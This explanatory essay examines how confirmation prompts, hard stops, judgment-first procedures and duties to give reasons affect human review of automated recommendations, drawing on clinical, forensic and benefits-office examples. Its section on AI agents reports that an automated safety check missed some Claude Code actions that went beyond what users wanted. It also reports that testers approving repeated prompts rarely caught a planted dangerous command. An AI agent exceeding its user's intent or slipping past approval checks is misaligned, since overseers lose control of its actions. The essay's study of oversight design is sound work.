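Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City to find out why clinicians stop responding to alerts. Each clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

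The researchers compared two explanations: overload, in which people receive more prompts than they can properly consider, and desensitisation, in which the same prompt loses its effect over time. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also lower when more reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, whereas desensitisation would predict a decline.

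This was an observational study, so the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Earlier research that Ancker and colleagues cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, in responses to prompts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial. The evidence for overload is still a reason to remove uninformative prompts before redesigning the rest, because changing the colour of a warning is unlikely to help a caseworker who sees eight warnings on every claim.

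### When the software blocks the decision

If people dismiss warnings, an organisation may want to make the warnings harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this approach in a trial published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking them together greatly increases the risk of bleeding, but some patients need both.

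Penn Medicine, the university's health system, distinguishes three levels of intervention. A soft stop displays a warning that the clinician can dismiss, while a hard stop blocks the order. The trial used a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient method to certify that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened.

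Clinicians responded as intended if they did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). At the control group's rate, clinicians would have responded as intended to only about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the nearly hard stop led them to drop roughly 85 more orders.

However, four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group did not receive a drug when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. The ethics board ended the trial after about six months, although Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had first rejected the study because it thought the alert would so obviously work that a control group would be unethical.

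The trial's main outcome could not reveal this problem because it counted dropping an order as the "desired response" whether the order was dangerous or necessary. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it blocked all payments above €5,000 and counted every abandoned payment as a caught error. It would also need to know how many of those claimants were entitled to the money and how long they waited for it.

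The four delays might still be justified if many of the 85 dropped orders would have caused serious bleeding, but the order counts are not enough to determine this. They do show that a hard stop needs a fast route for exceptions, because the people with a valid reason to proceed may also be the ones most harmed by waiting.

### Prompting every case or selected cases

An organisation can also reduce the number of prompts. In the benefits office from the earlier example, the AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. The office could require confirmation for every case, or only for the 100 it considers risky. Suppose those 100 cases contain 30 of the 50 errors.

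| | Prompt on all 1,000 cases | Prompt on 100 selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that get a prompt | 50 | 30 |
| Errors without a prompt | 0 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations that get a prompt | 950 | 70 |
| Share of prompts that concern an error | 5% | 30% |

If every case has a prompt, a caseworker who always clicks "confirm" is right 95% of the time and soon learns that the prompt rarely matters. If only selected cases have one, nearly one in three prompts concerns a real error, so checking is more rewarding. But the caseworker then gets no prompt for the other 20 errors.

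Whether universal or selective prompting catches more errors depends on how caseworkers respond. If prompts lead them to catch a share *a* of errors when every case has a prompt, and a share *b* of the errors in selected cases when only those cases have one, the two approaches catch 50*a* and 30*b* errors. Selective prompting catches more only if *b* is greater than 5*a*/3. For example, if universal prompting catches 20% of errors, selective prompting must catch more than 33% of the errors in the selected cases. If universal prompting catches over 60%, selective prompting always catches fewer errors, because it can catch at most 30.

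False overrides strengthen the case for selected prompts. Suppose that caseworkers, when prompted, overturn 2% of the correct recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. Universal prompts would then add 19 wrong decisions, and selected prompts would add between one and two. At a 20% catch rate, universal prompts would prevent 10 errors and cause 19, so the office would make more wrong decisions than it would with no prompts.

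A confirmation step can work even when few of its prompts catch an error. In the New York emergency departments, clinicians backed out of only about 1 in 200 ordering sessions because they had selected the wrong patient, yet wrong-patient orders fell. Clinicians could check that they had the right patient in seconds. Checking whether a benefit recommendation is right may take 20 minutes, so people have far more reason to skip it.

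The office also has to choose the cases well. If it picked 100 at random, it would expect to include only five of the errors. It could instead select large payments, refusals, or cases where the documents conflict with the AI's summary. The system's own confidence score is useful only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. Caseworkers may also assume that a case without a prompt has been cleared, which would make the 20 remaining errors harder to catch than before. The office therefore still needs to review the other 900 cases in the ordinary way.

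### Approval prompts in AI agents

AI agents have made confirmation steps much more common. An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands, and the user may have to approve each one. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

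Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude's requests for permission, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. The company took this as a sign that many users were approving by reflex, but the rate alone cannot prove that, since most commands are safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. This suggests that they engage more with a single decision about the whole task, although they may reject a plan out of preference and not because it is dangerous.

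An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check, in which another AI model examines each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%.

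These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The experiment also measured how often testers detected the dangerous command but did not show how often they refused harmless ones. Even so, the low refusal rate after many prompts is a serious warning about relying on repeated approval, especially because the dangerous command was meant to be obvious.

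Many users had already weakened the safeguard. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used a mode that bypasses approval or told the software to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about AI agents, links 80 of the reports to automatic approval. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

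Anthropic responded by replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. It released the check as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from 14 August. The check lets low-risk actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In October the company said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. OpenAI has similarly given its programming agent, Codex, an optional mode that approves low-risk requests automatically.

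The automated check makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Fewer prompts will not help much if the remaining ones are uninformative. Of the 290 reports about AI agents, 31 involved prompts that users could not properly assess, often because the prompt showed a command without its effects. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any code. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Sending a file may be harmless unless the agent has just copied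 confidential data into it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes confirming the goal before the agent starts, requiring approval only for risky actions, and letting users restore an earlier state when something goes wrong. These are proposals for future research to test. If users can restore an earlier state, they don't have to spot every error in advance. This works for an edited file, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

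## Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

Under a judgment-first procedure, a benefits caseworker reads the claim, enters "grant" or "refuse", and only then opens the AI's recommendation. The caseworker can still change the decision, but the first entry stays on file.

In a judgment-first procedure, the caseworker has to work out an answer from the file and record it before seeing the AI's recommendation, whereas a confirmation step comes afterwards. Parallel review applies the same idea to two people, who each reach a judgment before seeing the other's.

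### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for early information to pull later judgments towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and with an AI system's suggestion. Their final estimates gave the AI's figure a weight of about one half, slightly less than their own independent estimate. A pathologist who had estimated 40% and then saw a suggestion of 60% would typically end up near 50%. Estimates moved towards the suggestion whether it was better or worse than the pathologist's own.

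Anchoring affects some people more than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers gave the correct "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 readings both times. Inexperienced readers therefore had the most to gain from judging a scan before seeing the marks.

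### What a first answer reveals

A recorded first answer also lets an organisation see when people defer to the AI. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered alone and then again with AI advice.

| First answer | Final answer | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 109 | 1,131 |
| Right | Wrong | 94 | 62 |
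| Wrong | Right | 19 | 200 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 264 | 281 |

People's final answers contained 358 mistakes on the questions where the AI was wrong. Only their first answers show that they had already made 264 of those mistakes alone and, in the other 94 cases, changed a correct answer after seeing the advice. The two kinds of mistake call for different remedies, since better training might help with the 264 but wouldn't necessarily stop people from abandoning a correct answer.

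*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines the "switch fraction" as the share of cases in which people change their answer to match the AI's. But not every change is deference. In Chen and colleagues' data, people dropped 62 correct answers even though the AI was also right, so some changed their minds for other reasons or answered carelessly.

Recording a first judgment did not reliably protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, they gave up 46% of their correct first answers. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse if they had seen it first. EDPS recommends the procedure mainly to detect automation bias, and advises auditors to examine whether reviewers should see the system's output before or after they decide.

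### The experiment on cognitive forcing functions

Cognitive forcing functions are interface rules that make people think before they see or accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

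The researchers compared six conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's suggestion with an explanation
- the same, with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain
- a suggestion that participants saw only if they clicked a button
- a suggestion that appeared after participants had given their own answer
- a suggestion that appeared after a 30-second wait

The last three conditions were the forcing functions. In the fifth, participants recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Each participant worked under two conditions, and some also tried designs that the paper doesn't report.

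| Outcome | No AI | AI without forcing | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions, seemingly because it made people reject some good advice as well as bad. Given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

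The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from each other, so the result doesn't show that a recorded first judgment works better than a 30-second wait. The wait may work because people form their own answer while they have nothing else to do.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses a procedure based on staff preference could therefore pick the one that catches the fewest errors.

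The benefit also varied with people's "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split participants in half by this trait. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% in the half with the higher need for cognition. In the other half, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. The halves differed less on the simpler task of finding the right ingredient, where both improved by roughly 20 points. The people who benefited most also liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones.

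### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Online workers choosing ingredients have little at stake and no professional routine. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first and could then revise them.

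When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own judgment first. Most of the difference came from less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists examined these more carefully whatever the AI showed.

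Judging first did not produce better diagnoses overall. Accuracy was 90% with the judgment-first procedure, 91% when the AI's results came first, and 94% for the AI alone. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 entries after seeing the AI's results, or about 5% of the entries where they had disagreed with the AI. They reported that the AI was useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, although with so few radiologists this difference could be due to chance. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first did not noticeably slow the radiologists down.

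Everett, Bunning and colleagues found a similar result for overall performance in a 2026 trial with a language model, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). However, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16).

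These clinicians were much more willing than the veterinary radiologists to revise their answers. Among those who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. The system summarized where they and the AI agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis, which may have made it easier to reconsider.

In the trial, the judgment-first procedure also seems to have biased the AI's answers towards the clinicians', because clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, but in only 3% when the AI went first. An organisation can avoid this by having the system produce its answer without access to the reviewer's.

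### Clinging to the first answer

The main objection to recording a judgment first is that people become attached to what they have written and then reject good advice. The veterinary study and the diabetes experiment both support this objection. In the diabetes experiment, there were 481 cases in which a person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and people stayed wrong in 281 of them. Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance to switch in a larger analysis.

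*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI system and 27 participants who had answered first. Participants who were more confident in their initial answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), even after the analysis accounted for who was right. The analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't show that writing down an answer made people more confident.

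People may undervalue advice for other reasons too. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which AI assistance did not improve the average accuracy of 227 radiologists, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed showing the AI's answer only when the clinician is unsure. This would require a measure of the clinician's confidence beforehand, which the clinician could record with a first judgment.

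Whether clinging outweighs the protection from bad advice depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the procedure raises accuracy by *g* points on cases where the AI is wrong and lowers it by *l* points on cases where the AI is right. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the procedure improves overall accuracy only when

*e* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

For the findings where Fogliato and colleagues had the most reliable correct answers, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. At those rates, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI's error rate is above a threshold of 2/(4 + 2), or about 33%. Buçinca and colleagues' averages for choosing the right ingredient give a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong and an implied loss of about 5 when it was right, so the threshold is about 21%. These are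 rough figures from small differences, and the second combines three forcing functions. Both thresholds are still far above the 5% error rate in the benefits office example.

An office with an accurate AI should therefore hesitate to require a first judgment on every claim. It might still require one for refusals, if wrongly refusing a claim is much worse than wrongly paying one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Requiring a first judgment on a random sample of claims would also be enough to estimate how often caseworkers defer to the AI.

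### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic science has a more detailed version of the procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and documents its features and clarity before seeing the suspect's print and comparing the two. The examiner may revise the original notes within set limits, but must record each change.

The order matters because a smudged print is open to interpretation. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's clear print may start to find matching features in the smudge, a problem that contributed to the FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield in 2004. If the examiner has already written notes on the smudge, any feature added after the comparison is easy to spot.

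The same method could make first judgments in the benefits office more useful. Along with "grant", the caseworker would record the income on the payslips, the number of people in the household and any missing documents. If the AI then recommends refusal, the caseworker can see whether the disagreement is about a fact or a rule. Changing a recorded income figure to match the AI's would also be more conspicuous than changing "grant" to "refuse".

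### When the AI has already influenced the reviewer

A judgment-first procedure assumes that the reviewer starts without knowing what the AI concluded, which isn't true if the AI selects the cases. A caseworker who receives only claims flagged by a fraud detector knows the AI's conclusion before opening the file, and never sees the claims the detector missed.

Even a label in a list can have this effect. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see whether the AI had tagged an examination as normal before they read it. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported software, then switched to other software for the rest, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. To keep first judgments independent, an organisation would have to hide such labels and mix unflagged cases into the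 queue.

When the AI drafts a letter, such as one explaining a refusal, asking the caseworker to write a full letter first would remove most of the time saved. Before opening the draft, the caseworker could instead note the decision, the rule that applies and the facts the letter must mention. Comparing the draft with these notes could help them spot omissions that are easy to miss in fluent text. It wouldn't reveal a mistake in a detail they hadn't written down, so the caseworker would still need to check the draft against the file.

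### Emergencies and careless first answers

EDPS recommends recording a judgment first only for tasks that are not time-sensitive. In an emergency, even a short delay can do harm, yet the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* anchored more strongly on the AI under time pressure. One alternative is to provide information without a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two versions of a display for trauma teams, one that only summarises patient information and one that also recommends treatment. With the first version, the team still has to reach its own decision but doesn't have to stop and record it.

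The procedure also fails if reviewers enter a careless first answer because they know the AI's answer will follow. A caseworker might enter "grant" for every claim and then accept whatever the AI recommends. The file would show two judgments when the caseworker had made none, and the changes from "grant" to "refuse" would look like careful reconsideration.

Participants in both experiments showed signs of low effort. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so their results describe the more attentive workers. In the veterinary study, about three-quarters of the radiologists' likelihood estimates stayed at the default of 0%. Many of those findings were probably absent, but Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether a radiologist had judged the likelihood to be 0% or had skipped the slider.

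An organisation should therefore leave the first answer blank instead of filling in a default, and ask caseworkers for facts it can check against the file. Making the evidence easy to open may also help. In the experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people evaluated an AI system's fact-checks with the source documents one click away in the same window, and most often named those documents as the most useful information. The organisation could also withhold the AI's output on a random share of claims and let the first judgment stand as the decision. Caseworkers who don't know which claims these are can't count on the AI to correct a careless answer.

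## Duties to give reasons

A first entry of "grant" or "refuse" records a caseworker's conclusion without the reasons for it. Under a duty to give reasons, the caseworker might write, "Refused because the March payslip shows €2,400, which is above the limit for a household of two." To write that honestly, the caseworker has to open the payslip and look up the limit, and anyone who doubts the decision can check both.

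A duty to give reasons could improve decisions in two ways. Looking for a reason may send the caseworker back to the evidence, and expecting someone to read it may make them more careful from the start. Both effects depend on who reads the reason and which decisions require one.

### Who reads the reasons

Some duties to give reasons serve the person affected, who needs the reasons to understand the decision and challenge it. Article 86 of the AI Act, for example, entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. But a caseworker usually writes the letter giving reasons after deciding, often from a template, so this kind of duty may do little to improve the decision.

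Some reasons stay on file for a supervisor, an auditor or a court. They can record doubts that would confuse a claimant, such as "employer's address doesn't match the payslip, but the tax record confirms the income". But perhaps nobody will ever read these notes. Reasons that colleagues see in their ordinary work have a more certain reader in the next caseworker on the claim, who may form an opinion of the person who wrote them.

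A duty to give reasons can apply to every decision or only to decisions that override the AI. Limiting it to overrides involves much less writing, but it also makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing with it.

### When accountability improves judgment

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean a person's obligation to explain and justify their decisions. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted hiring, distinguishes this from responsibility, the duty to complete a task. In the study, reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not make them verify the system's output more thoroughly, but telling them about the system's errors did. An on-screen notice that "you remain responsible for this decision" is therefore a poor substitute for asking someone to explain it.

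Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in their review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, that only some forms of accountability lead people to think more self-critically. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will answer for it to an audience, and they should not know that audience's view. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached their judgment than about the result.

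These conditions matter because people look for the easiest answer that will satisfy their audience. If a caseworker knows the manager is proud of the new AI system, the easy answer is to accept its recommendations and write "in line with the system's assessment". Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. If caseworkers don't know what the reader thinks, they can't take this shortcut and have more reason to anticipate objections from both sides.

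The timing of a duty to give reasons matters because people who have to explain a refusal they have already made will tend to look for arguments that support it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that accountability helps when people do not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A reason box that appears after the caseworker clicks "refuse" is therefore badly timed, unless the caseworker knew about it when opening the file.

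Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that an audience whose views are unknown is hard to arrange in an office where everyone knows the manager's opinions. An office could get closer by having caseworkers from another team read a random sample of reasons. The readers would also need to ask "how did you check this?" rather than "why did you disagree with the system?", since the second question makes their view obvious.

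Judging people on their reasoning does not always produce better decisions than judging them on results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* notes that researchers have long distrusted accountability for results because it can make people anxious and keep them committed to failing choices. But in the study's own ten-month forecasting tournament, people judged on accuracy made better forecasts than people judged on their reasoning. The forecasters eventually learned whether they had been right, whereas a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out, so judging people on their reasoning makes more sense in a benefits office than it did in the tournament.

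People can also change the reasons they give without changing how they think. The US National Academies distinguish between the effect that having to answer to colleagues has on what analysts say they think and its effect on how they actually think. Longer and more careful explanations from caseworkers are therefore not evidence of better decisions.

### Accountability and automation bias

Research on reliance on machines began with simulated flying. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

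Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions. Even so, they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid was therefore worth having, and the problem was how to make people check it.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. This result does not support asking caseworkers to explain only why they were slow.

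Professionals responded differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking. Pilots may have differed from students because they already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Experienced caseworkers, who have always had to justify refusals, might also change less than students.

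Accountability may matter more when a decision aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students whom the researchers held accountable.

When Wilkins reviewed the field in 2019, he found only two published experiments on accountability when people work with automation. In his own experiment, 40 participants played a simulation game. He told half that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared resources with the automated player, but the cause is uncertain because they also had different beliefs about data collection. He also noted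 that nobody knew how long such effects last. The experiments were short, but a caseworker may write reasons for years.

### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The best field evidence about written reasons comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of several ways to reduce such prescribing, including one called "accountable justification".

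The review *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes a pilot trial of the method. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for such an infection, the records software summarised the treatment guidelines and asked for a written reason. The doctor knew the reason would appear in the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor left the box blank, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

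In the main trial, another group of doctors received regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* gives the share of visits with an inappropriate prescription:

| Group | Before the trial | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |
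| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% |

Inappropriate prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the group prompted for written justification, but it also fell by about 11 points in the control group. The prompt therefore accounted for about 7 points of the reduction. Peer comparison reduced inappropriate prescribing by about 5 points relative to the control group. An office that introduces a reason box and only compares error rates before and after can easily overestimate the effect of the box.

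The smaller pilot trial shows how much the control group matters. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the prescribing rate for infections that never need antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all participants, with no significant link to any of the three interventions. Every doctor had completed a training module, and perhaps the module or knowing they were in a trial caused the fall. With so few inappropriate prescriptions left, the prompts also had little room to reduce them further.

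*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials in children, gives some support to the main result. It found that accountability and feedback reduced antibiotic prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone. But the effect may last only while the duty is in force. According to ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017), inappropriate prescribing rose again after the interventions in the main trial ended.

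The trial shows that having to write a visible reason can change what professionals do in ordinary work. It doesn't show which part of the prompt caused the change, because doctors got the guideline summary, the writing task and the audience together. The software also didn't use AI. It reminded doctors of guidelines that were right for these infections, while an AI system's recommendation may be wrong.

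Doctors in the antibiotic trial had to justify prescribing but not withholding the drug. The researchers were counting prescriptions that the guidelines advised against, so making prescribing harder pushed doctors in the right direction. A benefits office that requires reasons only for overrides also makes overriding harder, but some overrides are the corrections that review is supposed to produce.

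### The arithmetic of a one-sided duty

Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI's output is wrong. A wrong decision harms the caseworker by an amount *L*, whether they accepted a wrong output or overrode a correct one. Writing the reasons for an override takes effort *c*, measured on the same scale as *L*.

If the caseworker accepts the output, the expected cost is *pL*. If they override it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*, because the override is wrong whenever the output was right and they have to write the reasons either way. Overriding costs less only when

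*p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*L*).

If a caseworker doesn't have to give reasons for overriding a recommendation, they will override any that they think is more likely wrong than right. If they must give reasons that take 10 minutes to write (*c*), and they would spend 25 minutes to avoid a mistake (*L*), then *c* is 0.4 of *L* and the threshold for overriding rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The caseworker will then accept a recommendation that they think is 60% likely to be wrong.

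If accepting the output also requires reasons that take 10 minutes to write, *c* appears on both sides and cancels, so the threshold returns to 1/2. More generally, the threshold shifts with the difference between the time needed to write reasons for accepting the output and the time needed to write reasons for rejecting it.

| Duty | Reasons for an override | Reasons for accepting | Override if the chance of error is above |
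|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Overrides only | 0.4*L* | 0 | 70% |
| Every decision | 0.4*L* | 0.4*L* | 50% |
| Every decision, with ready-made text for accepting | 0.4*L* | 0.05*L* | 67.5% |

*L* is how bad a mistake is for the caseworker, which may be far less than how bad it is for the claimant. A caseworker who never hears about wrongly refused claims may have little to lose from them, though blame and performance targets can change that. If the caseworker minds writing the reasons more than making a mistake, the threshold is above 100% and they will never override anything.

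Suppose a caseworker correctly estimates that the AI is 60% likely to be wrong on each of 40 claims. Overriding all 40 would leave 16 wrong decisions. Under the one-sided duty, the caseworker accepts all 40, which leaves 24. The duty therefore causes eight more wrong decisions and saves 400 minutes of writing, or 50 minutes per additional error. If an office would use an hour of staff time to get one more claim right, this saving does not justify the extra errors.

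But requiring 10 minutes of reasons for every one of 1,000 claims would take about 167 hours. If the only benefit were avoiding those eight errors, that would be almost 21 hours per error. A quicker remedy is to ask for a single line of reasons for both acceptances and overrides. If an override takes one minute to explain, the threshold is 52% even when accepting requires no explanation.

The formula leaves out any improvement in the caseworker's judgment. If writing a reason leads them to open the payslip and discover that the AI misread it, *p* may rise from 0.2 to nearly 1. This is the main argument for requiring reasons when the caseworker accepts an output, because nothing else prompts a caseworker who trusts a wrong recommendation to examine it.

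### The Home Office tool and Kentucky's bail law

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend immigration enforcement cases for officials to act on. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests and publicised in 2024. The Home Office has described the tool as rules-based and said that an official reviews every recommendation.

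If officials must give reasons only when they reject a tool's recommendation, an official who thinks the recommendation is slightly more likely wrong than right has a reason to accept it. The size of this effect depends on how long the explanation takes and how much the official minds being wrong. It might be negligible if the official only has to choose a reason from a short menu. Under such a duty, a supervisor can also read why officials disagreed with the tool but can't tell whether those who agreed had examined the case.

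Kentucky adopted a different one-sided rule in 2011. It made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with a low or moderate risk score, and required judges to explain departures from it. Economist Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

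Giving a short explanation is probably a small burden for a judge who fears that a released defendant will commit a crime, so *c* was small compared with *L* in the formula. The Home Office example does not show that every one-sided duty will make people defer to a tool.

The duty to give reasons also did not ensure that judges treated similar defendants alike. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores. A written reason can make each override look plausible on its own, so someone has to compare many cases to see a pattern like this.

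For these defendants, Kentucky's rule required an explanation for the harsher decision, whereas the Home Office required one for disagreeing with the tool. A benefits office could do as Kentucky did and require reasons for every refusal, whatever the AI recommended. With *c* still at 0.4 of *L*, caseworkers would then override a recommendation to refuse if they thought it more than 30% likely to be wrong, and a recommendation to grant only above 70%. This makes sense if wrongly refusing a family's claim is worse than wrongly paying one. Caseworkers also couldn't avoid explaining a refusal by agreeing with the AI.

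### When it helps to discourage overrides

There is a reasonable case for requiring reviewers to give reasons only when they override a tool. If the tool is more accurate than its reviewers, many overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one, and requiring an explanation may prevent the most careless of them.

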